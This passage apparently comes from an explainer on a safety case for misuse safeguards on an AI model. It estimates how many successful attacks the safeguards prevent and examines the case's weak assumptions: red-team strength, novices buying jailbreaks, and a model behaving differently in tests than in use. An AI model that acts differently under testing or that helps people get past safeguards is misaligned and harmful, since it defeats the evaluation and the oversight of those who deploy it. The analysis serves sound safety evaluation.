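The assistant adds about 2.19 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.43 with them. The safeguards stop the many people who give up early but make little difference to the few who persist.

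The argument allows for the safeguards to fail eventually. Clymer and colleagues assume, as a placeholder, that the developer can correct a problem within a month, and they require the risk to stay below T even if the safeguards suddenly stop working during that month. In the example, a month without safeguards would add roughly 0.18 attacks.

Several other steps could fail. The safety case assumes the red team is more capable than individual novices, which is plausible, but a novice can buy or copy an expert's jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore watches black markets and buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford. The case also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the safeguards remain in place. Verified software could support the last assumption by showing that every request passes through the filters.

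The weakest step is the estimate of how many people will try and how long they will persist. The uplift model relies on surveys of experts for such estimates, and large attacks are too rare to provide much data for checking them. Suppose that 100 people, instead of 10, are willing to spend 50 weeks, and that 90 fewer give up after four. The assistant then adds about 3.6 successful attacks a year instead of 0.43, although the red team's results are the same. Red-teaming measures how long the safeguards delay an attacker, so more of it would not reveal a mistake in the estimated number of attackers willing to wait that long.
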